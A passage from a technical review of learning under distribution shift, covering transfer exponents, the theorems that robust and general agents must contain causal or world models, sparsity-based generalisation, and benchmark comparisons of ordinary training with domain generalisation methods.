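An exponent of 2 arises when the source has few cases near the boundary between the two labels. Suppose doctors at the source hospital send most borderline patients elsewhere, so that the density of patients near the correct cut-off is proportional to their distance from it. Misplacing the cut-off by a small distance t then misclassifies a share of source patients proportional to t². If borderline patients are as common as any others in the target, the same mistake misclassifies a share of target patients proportional to t.

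Transfer in the opposite direction has an exponent of 1, so transfer from one hospital to another can be easier than transfer back. A symmetric distance cannot represent this difference. When source cases cluster near the boundary, the exponent can be below 1, and source cases are then more useful than the same number of target cases.

For nₛ labelled source cases, nₜ labelled target cases and a class of VC dimension V, Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the smallest excess error that any method can guarantee is about

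min{ (V/nₛ)^(1/((2 − βₛ)ρ)), (V/nₜ)^(1/(2 − βₜ)) }

The numbers βₛ and βₜ lie between 0 and 1 and describe noise in the labels, with 1 the easiest case. The lower bound holds for exponents of at least 1, and an algorithm matches it up to constants and logarithmic factors. Unlike the upper bounds earlier in this section, this result also shows what no algorithm can achieve.

If the noise is the same in both environments, nₛ source cases are worth about nₛ^(1/ρ) target cases, ignoring constants:

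| Source cases | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 target cases | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 32 |

These figures can guide spending on labels. When the exponent is 2 and there is little noise, reaching an excess error of 1% takes about 100 target labels or 10,000 source labels for each unit of V. In that case, buying source labels is cheaper only if each one costs less than a hundredth of the price of a target label.

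The analyst doesn't need to know the exponent in advance. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure that buys source and target labels in batches of equal cost, doubles the spending each round, and stops when either dataset is provably good enough. It needs a large unlabelled sample from the target, and its total cost is close to that of the cheaper option. They call their procedures theoretical.

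The exponent can be small even when the discrepancy is large. In one of their examples, source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target cases evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct cut-off is 1/2. Any cut-off's target error is at most twice its source error, so a source error of 1% means a target error of at most 2%. But the discrepancy Δ is 1/2, because half the source cases lie above 1, where there are no target cases, so the three-term bound only limits the target error to 51%.

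The theory mostly assumes that the best predictor in the source is also the best in the target. Otherwise, learning from the source alone leaves the excess error that the best source predictor has in the target, and more source data doesn't reduce it.

### When two samples beat either one

The formula is a minimum of two terms, one for each dataset. Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that, surprisingly, someone who knew which dataset was more informative could discard the other and still do as well as anyone with both, up to a constant factor.

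It is hard to know which dataset to keep. Comparing the two resulting models on held-out target data is accurate only to about 1/√nₜ, or 0.1 for 100 cases, and the source model's error might be far smaller than that. The proposed algorithm avoids the choice. It considers only predictors whose error on the target sample is close enough to the lowest possible that chance could explain the difference, then picks the one with the lowest error on the source sample.

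More recent work on regression finds that using the source and target samples together can give much better estimates than using either alone. In *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, Zhou and Yang (2025) study covariate shift when the outcome is a smooth but otherwise unknown function of an input between 0 and 1, plus noise. Target inputs are spread evenly over this range. Source inputs have density a·x^(a−1), so when a is large, very few lie near 0.

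Take a function with a bounded slope and a = 4. Ignoring constants, the smallest mean squared errors that any method can guarantee are:

- nₛ^(−1/2) from the source data alone;
- nₜ^(−2/3) from the target data alone;
- (nₛnₜ)^(−1/3) from both, if nₜ is between √nₛ and nₛ.

With a million source cases and about 31,600 target cases, either dataset alone gives an error of about 0.001, and both together give about 0.0003. Reaching 0.0003 with target data alone would take about 178,000 cases. The target data cover the region near 0, where the source has almost nothing, and the much larger source sample covers the rest. Outside that range of sample sizes, combining the data doesn't improve the rate. It also doesn't improve the rate when a is below 2.5, because the source is then dense enough near 0 that its cases count as much as target cases, up to a constant.

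Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, explains more generally when this happens. With nₛ source cases of density p(x) and nₜ target cases of density q(x), the number of cases near a point x is proportional to nₛp(x) + nₜq(x), and the error there falls as this number grows. This error is then averaged over the target's cases. If one term is much larger wherever most of the average error arises, the corresponding sample alone sets the rate. The samples reinforce each other if the two terms are comparable over a large enough part of the target.

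Zamolodtchikov measures how often target cases fall where the source is sparse by averaging p(x)^(−γ) over the target and finding the largest γ for which the average stays finite. The same calculation with q(x) in place of p(x) measures how sparse the target is in its own tails. These two numbers, together with the smoothness of the function and the sample sizes, determine which rate applies. For example, if source and target are both exponentially distributed and the target's mean is twice the source's, the formulas give the same three rates as Zhou and Yang's example, apart from logarithmic factors.

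These findings don't contradict Hanneke and Kpotufe, who ask what one can guarantee for every pair of distributions with a given exponent. The hard cases in their proof put all the data on a few separate points. Zhou and Yang make a similar observation about an earlier regression result in which the better sample alone set the rate. With particular smooth densities, each dataset can have plenty of data in regions where the other has little. An analyst with a large old dataset and a moderate new one should therefore usually keep both, if P(Y | X) is the same in the two environments. The gains found in 2025 and 2026 all depend on that condition, and one cannot tell from the sample sizes whether it holds.

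### Far apart with the same mechanism, or close with the opposite one

Someone who starts from causal structure can object that distance between distributions is the wrong measure, because the mechanism one needs can stay the same when two distributions are far apart and can reverse even when they are close.

To illustrate the first half of the objection, suppose Y = X + noise in both environments, and X has variance 1 in both but mean 0 in the source and 10 in the target. The KL divergence is 50, and a classifier could tell source cases from target cases almost perfectly. But predicting Y by X has the same error in both environments.

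Learning theorists have partly answered this. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which the source and target inputs lie on spheres of different sizes. They share no inputs, so the KL divergence is infinite. But the predictors are flat boundaries through the centre, whose output depends only on a point's direction, so the transfer exponent is 1 and a source case is as useful as a target case. The exponent gives the right answer here because, like Δ, it depends on which predictors are available, whereas the KL divergence depends only on the distributions.

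The two-worlds example is enough for the second half if one compares only the inputs, since X has the same distribution in both worlds while its relation to Y reverses. A distance that includes the outcome would detect that reversal, and a small value guarantees that a predictor's average error changes little. A reversal can still matter a great deal to someone who plans to act on the relation.

Suppose doctors give a drug to a random 1% of patients. In the source, 90% of treated patients recover, compared with 50% of the others. In the target, the drug does harm, and only 10% of treated patients recover. The probability of any event differs by less than 1 percentage point between the two distributions, so a model that predicts recovery will have almost the same average error in both. But if an official in the target relied on the source data and ordered the drug for everyone, only 10% of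 patients would recover instead of the expected 90%.

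## The view that a robust agent must have learned a causal model

The researchers in the previous sections start from data and ask what one can safely do with it in a new environment. Others start from an agent that already does well after many changes in its environment, such as an official who decides whether to order a drug, and ask what the agent must have learned.

An early version of this idea is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that it shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that such a function can be trivial. For example, in a room that loses heat at a constant rate, a heater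 that always runs at the same power keeps the temperature steady, but few people would call it a model of the room.

Richens and Everitt avoid such trivial cases by requiring the agent to do well after many different interventions. They conclude that an agent that meets this requirement must have learned a causal model of its environment.

### The decision task and the shifts

The agent observes some variables, or none, and makes one decision. It then receives a utility that depends on the decision and on some variables in the environment. Its policy is the rule it uses to decide, and its regret is the expected utility it loses relative to the best policy in that environment. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision does not affect the environment, just as a forecast does not affect the weather. They also assume that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed,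 since otherwise one fixed policy would work everywhere.

The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by applying a fixed function to its own value, regardless of the values of other variables. Setting X to 0, adding 3 to it, and reversing it are all local. An intervention that made Y depend on X would not be local, and it would create a cycle if X already depended on Y. Using only local interventions therefore avoids assumptions about the graph. The agent must also handle mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. It knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise in the new environment.

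Richens and Everitt prove three theorems about this task:

1. For almost all environments, anyone who knows the utility function and an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly.
2. If the agent's regret is at most δ after every such shift, one can recover an approximate model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ. The recovered graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows for weak effects.
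3. Conversely, a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find an optimal policy after any intervention, and an approximate model is enough for low regret.

The exact version of the last result, which holds for any utility that depends on the modelled variables, was already known from the theory of transportability. So if an agent performs one task optimally after every shift, its policy contains enough information to work out how to perform any other task that depends on the same variables.

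### Recovering the model from a doctor's choices

The proof works by finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent's best decision switches. Richens and Everitt illustrate it with a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have disease X, disease Y, or both. The benefit of pain relief depends on which diseases a patient has. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but it is possible to intervene on them.

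Suppose the drug's benefit minus its cost is −2 for patients with neither disease, 2 for those with one and 4 for those with both. For patients who don't get the drug, this value is 0. An observer knows these values and sees the doctor's decisions, but does not know how common the diseases are or whether one causes the other.

The observer starts by asking what the doctor would do if X were absent in everyone. The doctor withholds the drug, so its average benefit must be negative, but the observer can't yet tell by how much. Now consider a mixture in which a random fraction q of patients have had X removed and the rest have both diseases. The doctor cannot tell the patients apart and makes one decision for all of them. If A is the average benefit with X removed, the average benefit in the mixture is

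q × A + (1 − q) × 4

The doctor gives the drug when q is small and stops at q = 0.8. At that point the average benefit is zero, so A = −4 × 0.2/0.8 = −1. With X absent, a patient gains 2 from the drug if Y is present and loses 2 otherwise, so an average of −1 means that 25% of patients have Y. Repeating the procedure with three other interventions gives the rest of the model:

| Intervention | Mixed with | Best decision switches at q = | Average benefit under the intervention | What follows |
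|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has X | everyone has both diseases | 0.80 | −1 | 25% have Y |
| Everyone has X | nobody has either disease | 0.40 | 3 | 50% have Y |
| Nobody has Y | everyone has both diseases | 0.91 | −0.4 | 40% have X |
| Everyone has Y | nobody has either disease | 0.42 | 2.8 | 40% have X |

Changing X changes how common Y is, but changing Y does not affect X, so the arrow runs from X to Y. The observer has recovered the graph and all its probabilities without seeing any diagnoses. A real hospital could do only part of this, because half of the interventions in the table would give people a disease.

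With more variables, the proof first identifies the mechanisms of the variables that directly affect the utility, then those of their causes, and so on. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that to control the utility despite disturbances, an agent must account for the utility's causes, and then for what affects those causes.

### When the doctor makes mistakes

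A doctor with some regret may switch a little too early or too late. If the regret can be up to 0.1 in the example, the doctor can switch anywhere that the two choices differ by at most 0.1. The observer can then conclude only that between 22% and 28% of patients have Y when nobody has X, and between 38% and 63% when everyone does. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still tell that X affects Y. With a regret of up to 0.5, the ranges widen to 7–39% and 0–100%, which overlap, so the observer can no longer be sure that there is an arrow from X to Y.

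Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agent chose at random whenever both decisions were within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the procedure still found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

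The simulation is more favourable than the worst case. An agent that chooses at random near the switching point errs about equally in both directions, so its mistakes largely cancel out over many decisions. In the example, a doctor who consistently over-prescribed would bias the estimates, making Y look more common than it is under both interventions on X.

### A hidden problem of causal discovery

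The theorems imply a limit on transfer learning. Suppose a method uses labelled source data and any available target data to produce a low-regret predictor for every local shift in the inputs X and the outcome Y. One could query these predictors to work out whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Since the method computed the predictors from the data, the data and the method's assumptions must already have determined the answer. Richens and Everitt conclude that this kind of transfer implicitly involves causal discovery.

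Labelled source data alone is not generally enough for causal discovery, as the two-worlds example showed. Unlabelled target data can help if the shift is known to affect Y. If making Y more common also changes the distribution of X, then Y causes X. Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can also help. Results that show when causal discovery is impossible also show when transfer is impossible, at least for methods that must handle all such shifts.

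Richens and Everitt stress that transportability theory had not already proved this, because it covers only assumptions expressed as a causal graph. A neural network may have other useful tendencies, such as a preference for smooth functions, that might have been enough for robust behaviour without any causal knowledge. The new theorems hold however the agent arrived at its policy.

### How demanding the conditions are

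The agent must do well after shifts in every variable that affects the utility, including variables it can't observe. Mixtures of local interventions can produce any distribution of the environment's variables, so this is a much stronger requirement than any real system has to meet. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove this. Some kinds of robustness need very little causal knowledge. In the earlier example where either the outcome or its effect could shift by up to 2, the best worst-case error came from ordinary least squares, which doesn't require knowing which variable causes which.

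Assuming that the agent knows which shift has occurred does not weaken the result, because an agent that has to detect the shift itself has a harder task and needs at least the same knowledge. A more serious objection is that the assumption is close to the conclusion. A doctor who prescribes correctly after hearing that X has been eliminated must in some sense know how common Y is without X, which is a causal fact. Richens and Everitt still find the result surprising, because the way a single decision changes in response to shifts reveals every causal relation among the variables upstream of the utility, even the hidden ones.

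Their theorems also exclude most problems in control and robotics, where actions change the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to these problems, including tasks with a sequence of decisions and incomplete observations. They also identify conditions under which one can recover the whole causal model from a single robust agent's behaviour and use it to derive optimal policies for other agents in the same environment.

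Finally, "almost all environments" excludes a set of measure zero, which means that an environment drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being in that set. In one exception, X affects only how widely Y varies around its average, while the expected utility depends only on that average. Changing X never changes the best decision, so we can infer nothing about X from the agent's policy. Such coincidences are unlikely in nature but could be more common in engineered systems, because engineers often design systems so that one quantity does not affect another.

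### A policy that contains the model without representing it

Richens and Everitt prove that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so someone with full access to the policy could work out the model. Their theorems don't show that the agent has a causal graph inside it, because they leave open how it stores the information.

The doctor could meet the condition by memorising sixteen numbers, the drug's average benefit under each combination of local interventions on the two diseases. Each disease has two values and therefore four local interventions: leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or reverse it. For any mixture of combinations, the doctor would take the weighted average of these numbers and prescribe if it was positive. This policy is optimal after every shift, and an observer could use it to derive the arrow from X to Y. But the sixteen numbers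 include neither the arrow nor the probability of either disease, and the doctor might be unable to say whether X causes Y.

Such lists quickly become impractical as the number of variables grows. With 20 two-valued variables, the doctor would need about a trillion numbers, while a causal model in which each variable has at most two direct causes needs no more than 80 probabilities. A system with limited memory may therefore have to store something closer to the causal model. This argument depends on how systems learn, which the theorems do not address. Experiments on trained networks are discussed later in this report.

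### Agents that pursue many goals

A related group of theorems varies the agent's goals instead of the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that takes actions to move between states in a fully visible environment with fixed rules. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, P(next state | state, action).

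A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if it achieves every goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Richens and colleagues prove that one can then estimate any transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can meet its goal either by signalling left and then having the door open at most k times in 100 presses, or by signalling right and then having it open more than k times. A competent agent signals left when k is well above 30 and right when k is well below. The value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of the probability that a press opens the door.

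If P is 0.3 and the failure rate is 10%, the error is at most 0.07 for n = 100 and 0.007 for n = 10,000. Even with a failure rate of 90%, it is at most about 0.02 for n = 10,000. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have precise information about its environment, even if it often fails.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning optimal only for goals that its next action must achieve, its choices put no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It would choose the first of two actions whether their chances of success were 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%.

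Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example with five positions in a row, where each attempt to move left or right can fail with some fixed probability. An agent that only has to reach the middle eventually is certain to succeed if it keeps trying, so it doesn't need to know these probabilities. If it has to go to either end and then return to the middle on the next step, it needs to know only which direction is more reliable. These cases leave some room for roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that an agent can act intelligently by reacting to it.

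Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot observe everything. For random choices, the failure rate must be below 50%. This condition rules out an agent that signals left or right by tossing a coin. Its choices would reveal nothing, yet it would achieve either-or goals like the one with the door half the time. Since the best possible probability is at most 1, its failure rate would never exceed 50%.

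### Agents that are good on average, or only in places

Every theorem so far requires good performance on every goal or after every shift in some large set, and a single bad failure breaks the assumption. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only a low average. The agent faces the same kind of choice as with the door, for every transition and every threshold k, and its regret as a share of the best possible success rate averages at most δ. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most

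t/√n + δ/c + a term of order 1/n

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). One can choose any γ between 0 and 1/2. It separates choices where one option is clearly better from close ones, where a wrong choice costs little.

The term δ/c does not shrink as the goals get longer, so an agent with some average regret may never have an accurate model. It could also be completely wrong about a few rare transitions.

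Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that agents are ever competent across all goals. They consider deterministic agents that choose by the current state and the goal, without remembering earlier steps. If such an agent is not perfect, they prove, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some long enough goal on which it does worse. Making n very large in the 2025 bound is therefore not an option for these agents. Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. If the failure rate on those goals is δ < 1/2, the error for that transition is at most

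1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

The table compares the three bounds for δ = 0.1. The probability P is 0.3, except in Nayebi's bound, which averages over all transitions. His figures use the best value of γ and leave out the small final term.

| Bound | Where the agent must do well | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | every goal up to length n | 0.07 | 0.007 |
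| Lu and colleagues | the test goals for one transition | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nayebi | all test goals, on average | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Certifying single transitions gives the best guarantee for shorter goals. However, the certification algorithm needs the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent only where the environment's behavior is already known.

An agent with a single goal needs far less information. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) start from complete ignorance of an environment with n states and m actions. They show that seeing a policy that is optimal for one reward function gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that differs between at least two states. There are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and each is optimal in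 an equal share of environments, because swapping the labels of the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is.

With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits, exactly the number needed to write down the policy. A full description of the environment takes 360 separate probabilities. To do one task perfectly in one environment, an agent therefore needs no information about the environment beyond what to do in each state.

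### What the agent must remember

If the agent can't see everything, low regret no longer reveals the transition probabilities, because environments with different hidden workings may produce the same observations whatever the agent does. Nayebi shows instead that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that require different predictions.

Suppose two patients have the same temperature today, but their histories give one a 90% chance of recovery and the other a 10% chance. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both histories must bet on recovery with the same probability for both patients. Whatever that probability is, the agent's average success rate is 44% below the best possible. An agent with lower regret must therefore have a different memory state after each history, but we can't infer from its regret how its memory represents the difference between the patients.

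### One environment or many

The theorems about goals concern many tasks in one environment, so they are less informative about transfer than the 2024 theorems. Kori and Russo (2026) observe in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that even researchers who write about robust agents often treat a world model as a set of transition probabilities. These probabilities describe the effects of actions only under further conditions, for example that the actions were random or that nothing unmeasured influenced both the action and the result.

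Nayebi points out that even when transition probabilities do describe those effects, they leave out two things. They don't determine counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who recovered with a drug would also have recovered without it. They also don't generally show how variables within the same state affect one another. Suppose that pressing a button produces a new pair of values for X and Y, with the same probabilities as in the two-worlds example. An agent could know these probabilities exactly and still not know whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If someone then installed the device that reverses X, the agent could not tell whether Y would change as well.

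## The view that varied data and all available features are enough

Most people who build predictors pool all the data they can get, give the model every available feature, and keep the predictor with the lowest average error. They don't draw a causal graph or search for invariant relations. Researchers call this approach empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training. Its defenders claim only that it does at least as well as the alternatives under the shifts that occur in practice, not that it works under every shift.

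### Why extra features and varied data help

A predictor that uses only causes discards information. Fever is an effect of infection, but it accompanies infection at every hospital. A doctor who ignored symptoms would have little evidence for a diagnosis, since nobody records most of the exposures that cause infections. In the earlier example with a cause X and a laboratory reading Z, leaving out Z doubled the error when the readings had not shifted, and reduced it only when they shifted by more than 1.41.

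Varied training data also reduce the harm from unstable features. Suppose that in the same example the data come from many hospitals, whose laboratories read too high or too low by amounts with mean zero and variance v. Least squares on the pooled data then gives Z a weight of 1/(2 + v). If v is 4, the weight is 1/6, which minimises the worst-case error for shifts of up to 2. The analyst doesn't need to know that Z is an effect or which hospital each record came from, but the hospitals must differ in the way that the target will.

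### The preference for rules that use few features

Finally, many rules fit the same training data. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The rule "answer correctly if that pixel is red, and give the opposite answer otherwise" fits these photographs perfectly but gives wrong answers when the pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to learn this rule, yet the standard theory of learning doesn't explain why it wouldn't. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle in 1946 with the word "grue", which means green until some future date and blue afterwards, so every emerald seen so far is both green and grue.

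Aaronson and his co-authors answer that good rules are sparse, meaning that they use few features. "Green" depends only on the stone, while "grue" also depends on the date. Their basic theorem assumes that the true rule uses at most k of n features and is the same in source and target. The learner considers only rules with at most k features and picks one that fits every training case. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, it needs about

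(d + k log n) / ε

source cases, where d is the VC dimension of the rules available on any k features. With high probability, the learned rule then has an error of at most ε in every target that meets one condition: the features used by the true rule or the learned rule must have the same joint distribution as in the source. All other features can change in any way.

The proof uses the fact that whether the two rules disagree on a case depends on at most 2k features. If those features have the same distribution in both environments, the rules disagree equally often in both, so enough source data makes disagreement rare in both. Irrelevant features add little to the amount of data needed. With k = 5, going from 100 candidate features to a million only triples the term k log n.

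The three-term bound in the section on distance is useless for the photographs because a predictor that uses the pixel can distinguish source from target perfectly, which makes the discrepancy Δ equal to 1. The sparsity theorem still gives a guarantee if the learned rule ignores the pixel. The theorem therefore doesn't require an analyst to list every feature that might change, whereas a selection diagram does.

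Sparsity does not replace the assumption that the true rule stays the same. For noisy labels, Aaronson and colleagues bound the target error by opt + λ + ε, where opt is the lowest possible source error and λ is the unknown term from the three-term bound. In the two-worlds example, the theorem's condition holds in both worlds, but λ depends on whether X causes Y.

A sparse rule may not use causes either. In the laboratory example, predicting from the cause X alone gives a mean squared error of 1, and predicting from the effect Z alone gives 0.67. A learner limited to one feature would therefore choose Z, but would do worse than with X if the laboratory's readings shifted by more than 0.87.

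Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on American census data from 2024. They predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. In each run, they trained on 80% of a sample of 81,451 Californians, then tested on the other 20% and on 58,797 Texans. A penalty on the size of the coefficients controlled how many of the 711 data columns the model used. The accuracies below give equal weight to people above and below the threshold:

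| Columns used | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| about 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| about 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| about 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in California barely changes beyond 100 columns, so someone tuning the model there would have had no warning of the drop in Texas. Part of the drop may come from how the data were coded, since columns for categories found only in California were all zero for Texans. The paper claims only an association between sparsity and transfer. It also doesn't show that training without an added penalty tends to produce sparse rules.

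### The record on images

Defenders of ordinary training rely more on benchmarks than on theorems. The best-known comparison is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which tested ordinary training and eight specialised methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all the environments but one and tested them on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings of each method per test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

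These are some of the average accuracies in new environments:

| Method | All datasets, tuned on sources | Coloured digits, tuned on sources | All datasets, tuned on target | Coloured digits, tuned on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 68.9% | 58.5% |
| CORAL (matches the features' means and covariances) | 67.2% | 51.7% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 51.8% | 69.2% | 70.2% |
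| Group DRO (gives more weight to environments with large errors) | 65.5% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 61.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Invariant risk minimisation had a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when they chose its settings using labelled target data, which someone facing a new environment doesn't have.

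Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). They describe augmentation as a way to remove features, since a network that sees each object in random colours can't rely on colour. They add that rival methods might improve with the same techniques. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the specialised methods gained so little because their penalties may raise the training error, which hurts accuracy in both source and target.

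Medical images gave a similar result. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two American collections of chest X-rays and tested them on one from abroad. Across eight diagnostic labels, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.862, and the best of seven specialised methods had 0.857. A network trained on the foreign X-rays reached 0.894, so ordinary training did lose accuracy on the new collection, but the specialised methods did not recover it.

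### Source accuracy as a guide to target accuracy

If better performance in the source reliably brings better performance in the target, special methods are less necessary. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether it does with more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, on a scale that stretches the ranges near 0% and 100%.

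For most pairs of environments, the points lay close to a straight line, which explained between 94% and 99.7% of the variation. Changing the type of model, its settings, the length of training or the amount of source data moved a model along the line but rarely off it. Models usually lost accuracy in the new environment, but by a predictable amount.

A simple theory reproduces the pattern. Suppose the two classes are round clouds of points in many dimensions. In the target, the distance between their centres shrinks to 70% of its source value, and the centres also move in a random direction. A linear classifier with 90% accuracy in the source then has about 82% in the target, and one with 99% has about 95%. The random movement hardly affects accuracy, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. But someone who knew the classifier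 could choose a direction that ruined its accuracy. The theory therefore explains shifts unrelated to what the model relies on, but explains little about what happens when a feature the model uses is reversed.

The relation between source and target accuracy has serious exceptions. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy in the source ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, the line explained only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch. Models first trained on a larger image collection followed a different line, so broader data can change the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, so that the models that do best in the source do worst in the target.

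### Tabular data

Much of the data in hospitals, banks and government is in tables, where causal methods might have an advantage because the columns are meaningful variables. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They included only tasks on which a well-tuned standard model had a statistically significant shift gap. The gap ranged from −1.25 percentage points, for predicting income in a new region, to −34.49, for predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer the next question correctly.

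Source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, and no method consistently beat standard models such as boosted decision trees. Source accuracy and the change in the outcome's distribution together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy. Some robust methods had smaller gaps between source and target accuracy, but also lower source accuracy. If a method lowers source accuracy from 85% to 80% and narrows the gap from 10 points to 5, target accuracy stays at 75%.

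None of these methods used knowledge of which columns were causes, a comparison that the next section covers.

### Newer results

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes ordinary training as hard to beat. Chen, Zhang and colleagues disagree in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024). They argue that ordinary training mixes features of the object with those of the environment, and report that a network designed to separate them compares favourably with the best existing methods.

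In the largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They call the gains from eight specialised methods marginal and find that no single method is best everywhere.

Their numbers are less favourable to ordinary training than this summary suggests. In each of ten comparisons with several training environments, three of the specialised methods had higher average accuracy than ordinary training. One of these, which gives the network extra tasks such as translating one signal into another, gained between 1 and 8 percentage points. Its largest gain was in diagnosing motor faults, where it reached 78.2% against 69.9% for ordinary training. Another, which trains features that do not reveal the environment, gained between 0.5 and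 4 points. On this kind of data, looking for invariance seems to help a little. All the methods remained far below the 99.9% that a network trained on the target motors achieved.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in standard image benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that the benchmarks are too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because the training data included similar images. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. Such overlap between training and test data helps someone who only wants a working system, since varied data is meant to include the target environment. But good results obtained this way are weak evidence of how a model will perform in an environment that the data did not include.

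### What if a correlation reverses?

Critics object that a benchmark with mild shifts can't show what happens when a correlation reverses. Zhang and colleagues tested such a reversal with American intensive care records. They gave the model an extra feature, a copy of the outcome (whether the patient died in hospital) with some entries flipped. In the target region, 90% of the entries were wrong. Without the extra feature, a model trained in the ordinary way had an AUC of about 0.88.

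| Average share of wrong entries in training | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

When the false feature was reliable in training, ordinary training and every specialised method did much worse than guessing. Choosing the settings on an additional region, where the feature was right half the time, raised ordinary training's score from 0.305 to 0.678, a larger improvement than any change of method produced. In a related test, making the training regions differ more from one another raised ordinary training's AUC from 0.388 to 0.556. Both results support the advice to gather varied data, but they also show that ordinary training can fail badly without it.

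Defenders reply that anyone can construct a reversal, and critics must show that reversals happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues themselves call earlier tests such as the coloured digits contrived. Whether relying on colour improves average accuracy depends on how common reversals are. Suppose a classifier that relies on colour is right 85% of the time in most environments and 10% of the time after a reversal, while one that relies on shape is always right 75% of the time. The colour classifier is more accurate on average unless more than about 13% of environments are reversed.

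The benchmarks are too small to show whether the true rate is above or below such a figure. If 13% of environments were reversed, a set of 15 unrelated tasks would contain no reversal about one time in eight. A hospital that can't tolerate a single failure of this size would care more about the 10% than about the average.

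## Do causal features predict better when real environments change?

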